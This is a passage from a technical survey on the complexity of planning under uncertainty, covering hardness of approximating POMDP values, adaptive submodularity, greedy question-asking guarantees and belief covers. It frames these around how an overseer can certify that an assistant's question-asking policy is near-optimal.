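EXP, in the last row, is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It is provably larger than P, so this row doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. The row applies when the description lists features of the state instead of the states themselves, as when thirty yes-or-no traits describe a billion possible users. However, the rewards in that proof are so large that writing one down takes exponentially many digits. Coming within a fixed amount of such a total requires extreme relative precision, so this row has little bearing on an overseer with a tolerance of 0.05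 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Turning a small gap into a large one

The earlier hardness proofs produce problems in which the best policy is worth either exactly 1 or slightly less. In one such problem, an agent sets the variables of a formula without seeing anything, and succeeds if a clause picked at random from the formula's m clauses is satisfied. If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, at least one clause fails, so the agent succeeds with probability at most 1 − 1/m. With 100 clauses, the best policy can be worth 0.99. An overseer with a tolerance of 0.05 doesn't need to distinguish 0.99 from 1, so it doesn't matter that distinguishing them is hard.

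Lusena and colleagues make it an obstacle by chaining m² copies of the problem together. The agent enters the next copy only if it succeeds in the current one, and it receives a reward of 1 only at the end of the last. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the agent can repeat it in every copy and is certain of the reward. If it has none, the agent's chance of getting through is at most

(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m).

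With ten clauses and 100 copies, the best policy is worth either 1 or less than 0.00003. The chain is short enough to write down quickly, so a fast algorithm that told these two values apart would solve an NP-complete problem.

This doesn't work directly for an agent that sees coin tosses and responds to them, which is the case that leads to PSPACE. In that game, the agent may lose only if one particular sequence of tosses comes up and chance then picks one particular clause. With 50 tosses and 100 clauses, the probability of losing can be about 10⁻¹⁷, so the chain would need an enormous number of copies.

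Lusena and colleagues therefore start from a much stronger result, which follows from Shamir's 1992 work on interactive proofs. Every problem in PSPACE translates into a game in which an agent and a coin take turns setting variables, and the agent's best chance of satisfying the formula is either above 1 − 2^(−c) or below 2^(−c), for any constant c one likes. The gap is now large from the start, but the whole formula has to be checked, because an agent that cannot satisfy every clause may still satisfy most of them. A process that remembered the values of all the variables would need exponentially many hidden states. Their process remembers only one:

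1. It secretly picks one variable and guesses its value.
2. The agent and the coin set the variables in turn, and the agent sees the results. If the secret guess turns out wrong, which happens half the time, the round ends without a reward.
3. The process goes through the formula and asks the agent to repeat the value of each variable as it comes up. If the agent contradicts the remembered value, it loses all rewards from then on. Otherwise it earns 2 if its answers satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't.

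An agent that lies about one variable in a hundred will probably not be caught in a single round, so the process repeats the round k times. In each round where the agent is ready to lie, it earns less than 1 on average and has at least a 1/(2n) chance of ending its earnings, where n is the number of variables. Lying can therefore add at most 2n to its total earnings, however many rounds there are.

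With 100 variables, 10,000 rounds and c = 10, the best policy is worth more than 9,990 if the agent can win the game and less than 210 if it can't. Up to 200 of that smaller value comes from lying. An estimate within half of the true optimum would be enough to tell the two cases apart. With suitable choices of c and k, the same holds for any other fraction below one. Lusena and colleagues use this argument to prove that a fast algorithm can approximate the optimal value of full-history policies within a constant factor only if P = PSPACE.

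When rewards are non-negative, it is easy to tell whether some policy earns more than zero, by checking whether any sequence of actions and observations leads to a reward. The hard part is determining whether the most a policy can earn is small or large.

The result also holds for a fixed tolerance on a bounded scale. The total reward in the example is at most 20,000, so dividing every reward by 20,000 puts the total between 0 and 1. The best policy is then worth either more than 0.499 or less than 0.011. An overseer who could estimate that value to within 0.2 could therefore answer a PSPACE-complete question.

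### Checking a policy with a tolerance

The gap also applies to checking a policy if the agent has the option of taking a sure amount v at the start. This is again an inference from the published theorems, which concern estimating the optimum. Suppose v is 0.011 in the rescaled problem. Taking v is the optimal policy if the agent can't win the formula game, but if the agent can win, this policy falls more than 0.48 short of the optimum and earns only about 2 percent of it.

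If an overseer had a fast test that approved every optimal policy and rejected every policy with a gap above 0.4, the overseer could use it to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. This holds even if the test can give either answer for the policies in between.

The limit on written certificates also applies to near-optimality. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some optimal policies have no short, quickly checkable proof even that their gap is at most 0.4.

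### When the agent only asks questions

The process that checks the formula has a hidden state that changes at every step, so these theorems do not directly cover an assistant whose questions leave the user's preferences unchanged. Sabbadin and colleagues address that case for deterministic answers. They conclude that no fast algorithm always finds a policy within a constant factor of the best, because such an algorithm would do the same for the set-cover problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cover within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size, whether ten times or a hundred.

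Their proof supports less than this. Each question subtracts 1 from the agent's net value, and the final reward equals the number of hidden states times the number of subsets. With 100 states and 50 subsets, the reward is 5,000, and an agent that works through the questions in any order loses at most 49, so its net value is within 1 percent of the best. The number of questions the agent needs remains hard to approximate, but it barely affects the net value. Sabbadin and colleagues only assert in a footnote that their translation preserves the quality of approximate solutions.

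The conclusion still holds, because Conitzer and Sandholm's set-cover construction gives a much larger gap, although they did not use it for this purpose. In this construction, the agent earns a reward only if it confirms state b within N questions. Suppose b has a prior probability of 0.5 and the reward is 1. The best policy is then worth 0.5 if N sets are enough to cover the other states, and 0 otherwise. Approximating this value within any factor requires distinguishing 0.5 from 0, which is NP-hard.

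This example also shows that checking is hard even without adding a voucher or anything else to the problem. The policy "ask nothing and stop" is worth 0. It is optimal if no N sets cover the other states, and otherwise it falls 0.5 short of the optimum, so deciding which case holds is coNP-hard. Allowing noisy answers cannot make the general problem easier, because deterministic answers are a special case. The example does rely on a strict limit on questions and a reward for certainty alone, neither of which applies to a booking assistant that is 94 percent sure of the right flight.

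### No limit on the number of steps

So far the agent has had a limited number of steps. If it can continue indefinitely, even unlimited computing time is not always enough. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem of this kind, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

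Accepting a near-optimal policy does not solve the overseer's problem. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest form of the result, which also draws on work by Condon and Lipton (1989). Even if the best achievable probability of success is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always determine which.

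The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) describes how to translate a simple program that only manipulates two counters into a POMDP in which the agent always sees the same observation. If the program halts, some policy reaches the goal with a probability above b, and if it runs for ever, no policy does so with a probability above a. The argument works for any a and b between 0 and 1, such as 0.01 and 0.99.

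If the best probability of success is above 2/3, some policy achieves more than 2/3 within a finite number of steps, and a computer that tries all finite policies in turn will eventually find it. If the best probability is below 1/3, this search never ends. No system of checkable proofs can cover all such cases, however long the proofs are. If one did, a computer could search for a good policy and for a proof at the same time, and one search would always finish. The computer could then always tell the two cases apart, which is impossible. In some problems, no policy does better than one that accepts a lottery with a 1/3 chance of success, but no certificate of any length can establish that this policy is less than 1/3 below the best possible.

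This impossibility does not apply to agents that only ask questions. Fijalkow and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of success as closely as desired when the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Agents that only ask questions meet this condition because their hidden state never changes. The bound on the algorithm's running time is triply exponential, however, so the result does not give the overseer a practical method.

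### Discounting

Discounting, a common feature of real problems, also limits how far ahead the overseer has to look. It multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. A discount of 0.95 can represent impatience, or a user who abandons the conversation with 5 percent probability at each step.

As Latha and colleagues note, ignoring everything after step N changes the total by at most γ^N · R / (1 − γ), where R is the largest reward in any single step. For γ = 0.95, R = 1 and an error of at most 0.05, the overseer needs

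0.95^N / 0.05 ≤ 0.05, so 0.95^N ≤ 0.0025 and N ≥ 116.8.

It can therefore treat the endless problem as one with 117 steps. For an assistant that can earn only a single reward of at most 1, at the end of the conversation, 59 steps are enough, because any later booking is worth less than 0.05.

Accepting an approximate answer helps here because an exact one is not always computable. Madani and colleagues proved that, even with discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy is worth more than v, so an overseer cannot always tell whether "take v" is optimal. But it can compute the optimal value to within 0.02, which is enough to accept the policy whenever its gap is below 0.05 and reject it whenever the gap is above 0.10.

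### A price on every question

A fixed cost per question has a similar effect, even without a discount. Suppose each question costs c and the final reward lies between 0 and 1. Perfect information is then worth at most 1, so a bound proved by Hay and colleagues limits an optimal policy to an average of at most 1/c questions, or 20 when c is 0.05.

This limits only the average number of questions, and a good policy might occasionally ask far more. By Markov's inequality, a policy that averages at most 20 questions asks more than 400 with a probability below 0.05. Forcing it to act after 400 questions lowers its expected reward by less than 0.05, because it could have gained at most 1 by continuing. The limit of 400 is very cautious. In the flight example, allowing only three questions lowers the expected reward by 0.014 compared with allowing any number.

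Either limit makes the problem computable, but not quick to solve. If the agent can choose among ten questions with two possible answers each, planning 117 steps ahead by brute force means examining 20¹¹⁷ branches, or more than 10¹⁵². Over 400 questions, a single policy must provide for more than 10¹²⁰ sequences of answers.

Formally, the running time is even polynomial. The numbers 117 and 400 depend only on the discount, the cost, the tolerance and the range of the rewards, so if these stay fixed, the time grows as a fixed power of the number of questions and answers. But a power of 117 is too large to be practical. And if larger problems come with larger stakes or relatively lower question costs, the limit on the horizon grows too and the hardness returns. Lusena and colleagues restore the hardness under a discount by raising the final reward just enough to cancel the discounting.

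### Guarantees for every problem and results on one

Like the hardness results for exact planning, these theorems rule out guarantees that cover every problem, but they don't rule out good results on many problems. Lusena and colleagues advise developers to stop trying to guarantee both speed and quality, and suggest that experiments may be the best way to judge an approximation algorithm in reasonable time.

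That advice suits a developer better than an overseer, because experiments don't supply an upper bound. Lusena and colleagues also describe a checkable stopping condition that is more useful to an overseer. Exact planning algorithms for problems without a time limit may never finish, but one can stop them once their policy is within ε of optimal. How long that takes varies enormously with the problem. With ten two-answer questions to choose from, looking three questions ahead involves 8,000 branches and looking twelve ahead involves about 4 × 10¹⁵.

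## When is a simple rule for asking provably close to the best?

An agent that always asks the question with the largest immediate gain is provably close to the best if answers have diminishing returns, meaning that a question never becomes more useful once other answers are known. Under the same condition, the overseer can compute an upper bound with a few additions. The condition is demanding, and the flight example doesn't satisfy it.

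### Diminishing returns from answers

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, gave the condition its exact form. Each question has a fixed answer that the agent doesn't know yet. Let ψ be the questions asked so far together with their answers, and let f measure what a set of answers is worth, before costs. The expected gain of question e is

Δ(e | ψ) = E[ f(ψ plus e and its answer) − f(ψ) | ψ ]

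The function f is adaptive submodular if Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ. It is adaptive monotone if no expected gain is negative.

Suppose the booking assistant has to collect five facts about a trip, worth 1 in total, from four sources. Each source independently either supplies all the facts it holds or gives no reply, and asking again doesn't help.

| Source | Facts it holds | Chance of a reply | Expected gain at the start |
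|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | dates (0.30), budget (0.20) | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Colleague | budget (0.20), hotel (0.20) | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Old booking | airline (0.15), seat (0.15) | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Travel desk | dates (0.30), airline (0.15) | 0.6 | 0.27 |

If the manager replies, the colleague can add only the hotel, so the colleague's expected gain falls from 0.36 to 0.18. If the manager doesn't reply, the gain stays at 0.36, so it can't rise in either case. Golovin and Krause prove that the condition holds whenever the answers are independent of one another and f has diminishing returns, as it does when f adds up the facts collected.

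### The greedy rule and its guarantee

The greedy rule asks the question with the largest expected gain, updates on the answer and repeats. If f is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, Golovin and Krause prove that k greedy questions earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best policy with k questions earns on average. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent has seen ψ and then switches to some other policy that asks at most k more questions. Because returns diminish, each of those questions adds on average no more than its expected gain at ψ. The switch therefore adds at most the sum of the k largest gains at ψ, which is at most k times the largest one.
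2. Now let the other policy be the best one with k questions. Extra answers do no harm on average, so the greedy questions followed by the best policy's questions are worth at least as much as the best policy alone. The switch therefore adds at least the greedy policy's current shortfall.
3. So the next greedy question closes at least 1/k of the shortfall on average. After k questions, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of it is left, which is always below 1/e.

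The remaining shortfall is at most 25 percent with two questions and at most 33 percent with five. The guarantee improves if the greedy rule is allowed more questions than the best policy. With three times as many, it earns at least 95 percent of what the best policy earns.

The guarantee also allows for errors in choosing questions. If the agent estimates gains by sampling and each choice falls short of the best gain by at most δ, the guarantee for k questions drops by at most kδ. Golovin and Krause cite a result by Feige that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger constant fraction than this 63 percent in general, even when the agent knows all the answers in advance and only has to choose which sets to combine.

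A guarantee of 63 or even 75 percent of the optimum is of little use to an overseer with a tolerance of 0.05. In the trip example with two questions, the greedy policy is worth 0.712, so the theorem only shows that the optimum is at most 0.712 / 0.75 ≈ 0.95.

### A bound the overseer can compute

The first step of the proof is more useful to the overseer than the theorem. It gives an upper bound, which Golovin and Krause call data-dependent, on how much any policy could add in the particular problem. To calculate it, the overseer only has to compute one gain per question and add up the largest gains.

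With two questions, the greedy policy asks the manager first. It then checks the old booking if the manager replied and asks the colleague if not. Its value is 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.712. The two largest gains at the start are 0.40 and 0.36, so no policy with two questions has a value above 0.76. The greedy policy is therefore within 0.048 of the optimum, and an overseer with a tolerance of 0.05 can accept it without evaluating any other policy.

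The bound applies whether or not the agent is greedy:

| Policy with two questions | Value | Certified gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.712 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Always manager, then old booking | 0.700 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Always travel desk, then colleague | 0.630 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

The second policy is good enough for a tolerance of 0.05, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

With three questions, the three largest initial gains add up to 1.06, which is useless as a bound because all the facts together are worth only 1. The overseer can instead apply the bound at the end of the agent's run. The greedy policy consults the manager, the colleague and the old booking, and is worth 0.916. Only the travel desk is left. Consulting it would add nothing if the manager replied, and 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 on average if the manager didn't, which happens with probability 0.2. The optimum is therefore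 at most 0.916 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.952, so the greedy policy is certified to be within 0.036 of it. In a larger problem, the overseer could average these remaining gains over simulated runs.

The same reasoning applies when each question carries a penalty. The overseer subtracts each question's penalty from its gain and leaves out any question with a negative result. If no questions remain, adaptive submodularity guarantees that stopping is optimal. Without that property, this check does not generally prove that the agent should stop.

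### Where the condition fails

The bound does not apply to the flight example, where f is the chance of booking the right flight, because f is not adaptive submodular. After one answer, each remaining question has an expected gain of 0, but if the second answer conflicts with the first, the third question's expected gain rises to 0.30. An overseer who applied the bound after the first answer would add the two expected gains of 0 to the current 0.80 and conclude that no policy could do better than 0.80. Asking both remaining questions reaches 0.896 before costs, which exceeds this supposed upper bound.

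Two questions can together settle a choice that neither helps with alone. Suppose the assistant can ask the user "Do you usually fly in the morning or in the evening?" and "Do you want your usual time or the other one?" The user answers truthfully, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The user wants the morning flight if the answers are "morning" and "usual" or "evening" and "other", and the evening flight otherwise. This is the exclusive-or function from logic, whose result depends on whether its two inputs differ.

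Either answer alone leaves each flight with a 0.5 probability of being the right one, so each question has an expected gain of 0 at the start. Once the assistant has one answer, the other raises its chance of booking correctly from 0.5 to 1. If each question reduces the reward by 0.05, an assistant that looks only one step ahead asks nothing and has an expected reward of 0.50, while one that asks both questions gets 0.90. An overseer relying on the bound would certify the assistant that asks nothing as optimal.

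Golovin and Krause construct larger puzzles of this sort, called "treasure hunting" problems, in which the answers to groups of questions jointly encode where a reward lies. Under standard complexity assumptions, no fast algorithm for a problem with n questions can guarantee to come within a factor of about n of the best policy.

Correlated answers can also violate the condition, even if f has diminishing returns for each fixed set of answers. Suppose two sources hold separate facts worth 0.40 each, and both reply only when the office is open, which has probability 0.5. The expected gain from asking the second source rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.40 once the first has replied.

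The greedy rule can also fall far short of the best policy when the time or effort a question takes depends on what was asked before it. *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that maps an unknown area by visiting places and taking measurements. The greedy rule is near-optimal if the only limit is the number of visits. If the robot also has a travel budget, the problem is no longer adaptive submodular, and greedy choices can do arbitrarily badly even when the robot knows the map. An assistant is in a similar position if a second question to a colleague takes less time or effort while the colleague is still on the phone.

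### Reaching a goal at the lowest cost

An agent may need to reach a fixed goal, such as collecting every required fact, at the lowest expected cost. The greedy rule then picks the question with the largest expected gain per unit of cost. Let Q be the value of f at the goal, and let η be the smallest amount by which f can fall short of Q. In the 2011 journal version of their paper, Golovin and Krause claimed that the greedy rule's expected cost is at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times the minimum.

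Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, found a gap in the proof. The proof sets a threshold and assigns each hidden state to the last point on its path through the question tree where the expected value of f is still below the threshold. It then assumes that the resulting groups don't overlap. Nan and Saligrama gave an example with five equally likely diseases, three tests and a threshold of 0.92:

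- The first test can leave diseases 1, 2 and 3, with an expected f of 0.68.
- The second test then separates disease 2, for which f rises to 1, from diseases 1 and 3, for which it rises to 0.88.
- Disease 2 therefore belongs to the group {1, 2, 3}, while diseases 1 and 3 belong to the group {1, 3}. The proof counts diseases 1 and 3 twice.

This showed that the argument was invalid, but left open whether the theorem was true. Golovin and Krause responded with a weaker bound, whose factor is the square of the original. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) removed the square, but its factor also grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. In *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022), Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan proved a bound of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) for a slightly narrower definition of f that still covers most applications. They compare the probability that the greedy policy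 is unfinished after spending t with the probability that the best policy is unfinished after spending a fixed fraction of t.

The original claim was false. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a problem with four hidden coins, each of which shows heads with a probability of about 0.28. Question a succeeds if coin 1 or 2 shows heads, question b if coin 3 or 4 does, and question c if coin 1 or 3 does. These questions cost 1 each. Question d always succeeds but costs 3.6. The agent needs one success, so Q and η are both 1, and the original bound would imply that the greedy rule is optimal.

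The best order is a, b, d, with an expected cost of 2.50. At the start a, b and c have equal gains, so a greedy agent may begin with c, which overlaps with both the others. It then continues with a, b and d, for an expected cost of 2.88, or 1.15 times the minimum. A tiny change in the costs breaks the tie and forces the agent to start with c. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a problem with a ratio of 1.3. Their example also refutes the squared bound for questions with unequal costs, since squaring a bound of 1 still gives 1.

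The best general bound is still 4(1 + ln(Q/η)). *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) cites it in a survey of earlier work dated October 2026. If the answers are independent, the greedy rule achieves 1 + ln(Q/η). For a goal of 100 facts of equal value, the general factor is 22 and the factor for independent answers is 5.6.

If the agent knows in advance which facts each source will supply, reaching the goal at the lowest cost is the set-cover problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than ln Q on every instance of that problem, so the guarantee is nearly the best of its kind. But an overseer would not accept a policy as near-optimal if it may cost 22 times the minimum.

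### Generalized binary search

Many problems of choosing what to ask amount to finding the true hypothesis among m candidates, where each hypothesis determines the answer to every question. Generalized binary search asks the question whose answers split the remaining probability most evenly. Golovin and Krause show that the total probability of the hypotheses ruled out so far is adaptive submodular, so the guarantees for greedy rules apply.

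The resulting factors depend on p_min, the probability of the least likely hypothesis. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) lists a bound of 2 ln(1/p_min) for questions with equal costs. This bound grows without limit as p_min approaches zero, even though the least likely hypothesis then hardly affects the average cost. Zhuo and Nagarajan avoid this problem with a different rule, under which the agent asks the question that rules out the largest expected number of hypotheses per unit of cost. The agent's expected cost is then at most 8(1 + ln m) times the minimum, for any probabilities, costs and number of possible answers.

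Szyfelbein's algorithm picks questions in groups instead of one at a time. Each group must have a low cost, and its answers together must split the candidates into sufficiently small sets. The agent asks questions from the group until few enough candidates remain, then picks a new group. Each round costs at most a constant times the optimum, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. The worst-case cost is below 3.65 log₂ m times the minimum, and the average cost, with all candidates weighted equally, is below 7.3 log₂ m times the minimum.

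With 1,000 candidates, Zhuo and Nagarajan's factor is 63, and Szyfelbein's are 36 and 73. An overseer can often certify a much smaller factor by measuring how many questions the agent asks on average. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses with yes-or-no questions takes at least log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 questions on average, so an agent that averages 12 is within 21 percent of the minimum. Al-Thani and colleagues used a similar lower bound, from Huffman coding, to test their greedy rule on real data, and report that the rule performed very well.

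Set cover also limits what a fast algorithm can guarantee here. Zhuo and Nagarajan state that doing better than a factor of ln m is NP-hard in general. Szyfelbein notes one exception, when all hypotheses are equally likely, all questions cost the same and the number of possible answers is fixed. For that case, Li, Liang and Mussmann proved that a greedy rule achieves a factor of order log m / log log m.

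### Asking only enough to decide

A booking assistant needs to learn only which flight to book, not everything about the user. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (Chen, Renders et al., 2017) describes a greedy rule for this called equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². The rule draws an edge between every two hypotheses that require different decisions, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The agent asks the question that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost, and stops when no edges remain.

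The total weight cut is adaptive submodular even in the exclusive-or example. The two questions have four equally likely combinations of answers, two for each flight, so there are four edges, each with a weight of 1/16. Whichever question comes first, its answer leaves one combination for each flight and cuts three of the four edges. The second answer cuts the last edge. The gains diminish from 3/16 to 1/16, and the agent asks both questions and books the right flight. When f was the payoff, each question had a gain of 0 at the start.

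Noisy answers fit the same scheme if each hypothesis is a complete pattern of answers to all the questions. In the flight example there are eight patterns, and the best decision for each is the flight that most of its three answers support. An agent that stops when all remaining patterns lead to the same decision will stop after two answers if they match and ask a third time if they don't, which is the optimal policy.

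This match depends on the cost of 0.05 per question. EC² is designed to minimize the cost of reaching the decision that all the answers together would support, whether or not the answers are worth that cost. At 0.10 per question, it would still ask 2.32 questions on average and earn 0.66, while asking once earns 0.70. Its guarantee, a factor that grows with log(1/p_min), bounds the cost of reaching that decision, not the net value that the overseer wants to certify.

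The number of patterns also doubles with every yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues therefore generate only the most probable patterns until these cover a chosen share of the total probability. On data from a system for troubleshooting customers' devices, they report a 16 percent better average cost than common heuristics.

### Chains of related unknowns

Some problems without diminishing returns can be solved efficiently because of how the unknowns depend on one another. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2009) gives efficient, exact algorithms for finding the best questions when the unknowns form a chain, in which each one depends directly only on its neighbours.

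Suppose an assistant reserves a desk for a user on each of 50 days, the payoffs of the days add up, and the user's plans for one day depend directly only on their plans for the adjacent days. Once the assistant has an exact answer about day 20, the plans before that day reveal nothing more about the plans after it. If each question subtracts a set amount from the total payoff, the assistant can then plan the two stretches separately, and split each again with another question. With three possible plans per day, there are at most about 12,000 combinations of a stretch and the known plans at its ends. The assistant can solve them all quickly by working from short stretches to long ones, even though there are more than 10¹⁵ sets of days it could ask about.

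Krause and Guestrin also proved that the problem becomes NP^PP-hard for polytrees, which are networks without loops in which an unknown may have several direct causes. Computing the exact value of a given set of questions is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if the answers depend on a single hidden variable and are otherwise independent. The flight example has that form, but the computation is easy there because the answers are equally reliable.

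### Verifying the condition

Since the bound can be wrong when the condition fails, the overseer has to verify the condition first. The condition depends only on f and the answer model, so the overseer doesn't need to inspect the agent. The overseer only has to check that no single additional answer ever raises the expected gain of another question, because longer histories add answers one at a time. This still takes up to 16 million comparisons with twelve yes-or-no questions, and about 4 × 10¹⁶ with thirty. Random checks can find a violation, and one is enough to show that the condition fails, but finding none doesn't prove that it holds.

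Proving adaptive submodularity from the structure of the problem is more practical. The overseer can confirm that the answers are independent and that f adds up facts, or that f is one of the functions already proved adaptive submodular, such as the edge weight in EC². Golovin and Krause show that a sum of such functions with non-negative weights is also adaptive submodular, and so is such a function capped at a fixed level. Harris and Nagarajan verify their four-question example by hand, using symmetry to reduce the proof to a few simple arguments and a table of seven cases.

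The condition depends on the answer model, so a proof for one model may not hold for another. If the condition holds under the true probabilities, the greedy guarantee still holds in a weaker form when the agent's probabilities are moderately wrong. For example, if the agent's probability for each hidden state is within 10 percent of the true one, Golovin and Krause's result guarantees 56 percent of the optimum instead of 63.

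Guarantees also exist for functions that only roughly satisfy the condition, mostly for sets of questions chosen in advance. One approach uses a submodularity ratio γ, the largest number for which the separate gains of any group of questions add up to at least γ times their joint gain. The greedy rule then achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the optimum, or 39 percent for γ = 0.5. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (2026) credits this analysis to Das and Kempe, and reports later proofs that it is tight and that no algorithm with a feasible number of evaluations can guarantee more. The bound guarantees nothing in the flight example, where γ is 0 because, after the first answer, the two remaining questions have separate gains of 0 and a joint gain of 0.096.

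*Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) considers functions that stay within a factor of 1 ± ε of a submodular one. The greedy rule guarantees a constant fraction of the optimum if ε is at most about 1/k, where k is the number of questions, but can lose that guarantee if ε is much larger. If ε = δ/k, the rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e − 16δ of the optimum. With twelve questions and δ = 0.01, the function must be within 0.08 percent of a submodular one, and the guarantee drops from 63 percent of the optimum to 47 percent.

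## When do the answers keep planning tractable?

Planning is tractable when the answers lead to few distinct beliefs, because the overseer can find the best continuation from each belief once and reuse the result. Unlike with diminishing returns, the overseer doesn't need to prove this condition in advance, because it can start the calculation and see whether it finishes. Other conditions on the answers also make planning easier, but they usually fail for an agent that learns only when it asks. The exception is a condition that holds whenever the hidden state is fixed, but the algorithm that relies on it is far too slow to use.

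### Few distinct beliefs

Thirty questions lead to only 61 beliefs in the flight example, partly because the order of the answers doesn't matter. When the hidden state is fixed and each answer depends only on that state and the question, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one factor per answer, and the product is the same in any order.

Suppose an assistant can choose from ten yes-or-no questions and may repeat them. Asking twelve questions can produce about 4 × 10¹⁵ histories but at most 226 million beliefs, counting those it could hold along the way. If the assistant instead has twelve different questions and can ask each only once, each question is unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", so there are at most 3¹² = 531,441 beliefs. With thirty such questions there can be about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the number still grows exponentially with the number of different questions.

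Beliefs that are merely close can share a calculation too. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong measure the distance between two beliefs by summing the absolute differences between their probabilities. A δ-cover of a set of beliefs is a collection of points such that every belief in the set lies within δ of one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest δ-cover. If the largest reward in one step is R and the discount is γ, the optimal values of two beliefs within δ of each other differ by at most δR / (1 − γ).

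Their algorithm searches the tree of histories to a depth that depends on the discount, and stores the beliefs it has evaluated at each level. When it meets a new belief within δ of a stored one, it copies the stored value instead of searching further. To estimate the optimal value to within ε, it uses

δ = (1 − γ)²ε / (2γR).

The running time grows with the number of levels times the square of the reachable beliefs' covering number at half this distance.

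For a discount of 0.95, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.05, δ is about 0.000066 and the search goes 131 levels deep. In the flight example without a limit on questions, 17 points cover every belief the assistant can reach. Once one answer leads by eight, the assistant is so nearly certain that all further beliefs in that direction lie within δ of one another. By contrast, covering every conceivable belief about ten hidden states would take more than 10³⁴ points. Tractability depends on how many of these beliefs the available questions can produce.

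The algorithm's estimate plus ε is an upper bound on the optimal value, which is what the overseer needs for a certificate. The overseer does not have to know the covering number beforehand. It can set a limit on computing time, and the bound holds if the search finishes within that limit.

Hsu and colleagues developed the covering number to explain why planning programs did unexpectedly well on a problem called Tag, in which a robot chases a target around a grid of 29 cells. Tag has 870 states, yet they report that their own program solved it approximately in under five seconds. The robot always knows its own position, so it is uncertain only about the target's. They show that the covering number is therefore at most 30 · (30/δ)³⁰. This is far lower than 870 states would suggest, but it still exceeds 10⁷⁵ for δ = 0.1, so the bound can't by itself explain the program's speed. The program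 was fast mainly because it sampled beliefs that good policies are likely to reach. Sampling can find a good policy quickly, but it can miss beliefs that a better policy would reach.

### A list of beliefs supplied by the agent

A single good policy usually reaches far fewer beliefs than all policies together, but Hsu and colleagues prove that planning is NP-hard even when an optimal policy reaches only a few. In their proof, a searcher moves between places, one of which contains a hidden target, and earns a reward at the end if its route passed the target. Some links between places are short and the others are twice as long. The best possible route visits every place once and uses only short links. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete. Finding an optimal policy is therefore hard, even though the policy is a single route and so reaches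 few beliefs.

Planning becomes fast again if someone supplies a suitable cover, which is a list of beliefs such that every belief an optimal policy reaches is close to one on the list. The algorithm computes values only for the listed beliefs, and its running time grows roughly with the square of the list's length. If an action could lead to a belief far from all of them, the algorithm gives that belief a value of minus infinity, which rules the action out. This is correct if the list is a valid cover, because an optimal policy would never reach such a belief.

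Hsu and colleagues assume that the list comes from an oracle, so they don't consider a false list. An overseer would more likely get it from the agent or its developer. Suppose the one-step booking assistant lists only the three beliefs it reaches itself, in which the morning flight has a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.2. After one answer, a second question could raise the leading flight's probability to 0.94, but that belief is not on the list, so the algorithm rules out asking again. It reports an optimal value of 0.75, and the assistant appears optimal when its value is 0.03 below the true optimum. Leaving beliefs off the list can only remove options, so apart from the approximation error, it makes the optimum look lower and the agent look better.

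No fast test can tell all correct lists of beliefs from incorrect ones unless NP equals coNP. This follows from Hsu and colleagues' proof, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. Even when no route uses only low-weight links, some optimal policy is a single route with a short list of beliefs. If a fast test could confirm that the list was correct, the overseer could compute the optimal value from it and prove that no such route exists. Every "no" answer to the Hamiltonian cycle problem would then have a short, quickly checkable proof.

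The overseer can still use an untrusted list safely in two ways:

- It can check that every question and every answer leads from each listed belief to another belief within δ of the list. The error analysis by Hsu and colleagues then applies to all policies, and the estimate is reliable. Such a list may have to be much longer, because it has to include beliefs that only bad policies reach.
- It can replace minus infinity with a number that is certainly high enough, such as the payoff from perfect information. An omission then raises the estimate of the optimum instead of lowering it.

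In the flight example with three questions, the second method uses the assistant's list of three beliefs to compute an upper bound of 0.82, which certifies a gap of at most 0.07. Adding the belief of 0.94 for each flight to the list lowers the bound to the true optimum of 0.78 and the certified gap to 0.03. Whoever wants the policy approved therefore has a reason to supply a good list, and a bad list cannot lead to a false approval.

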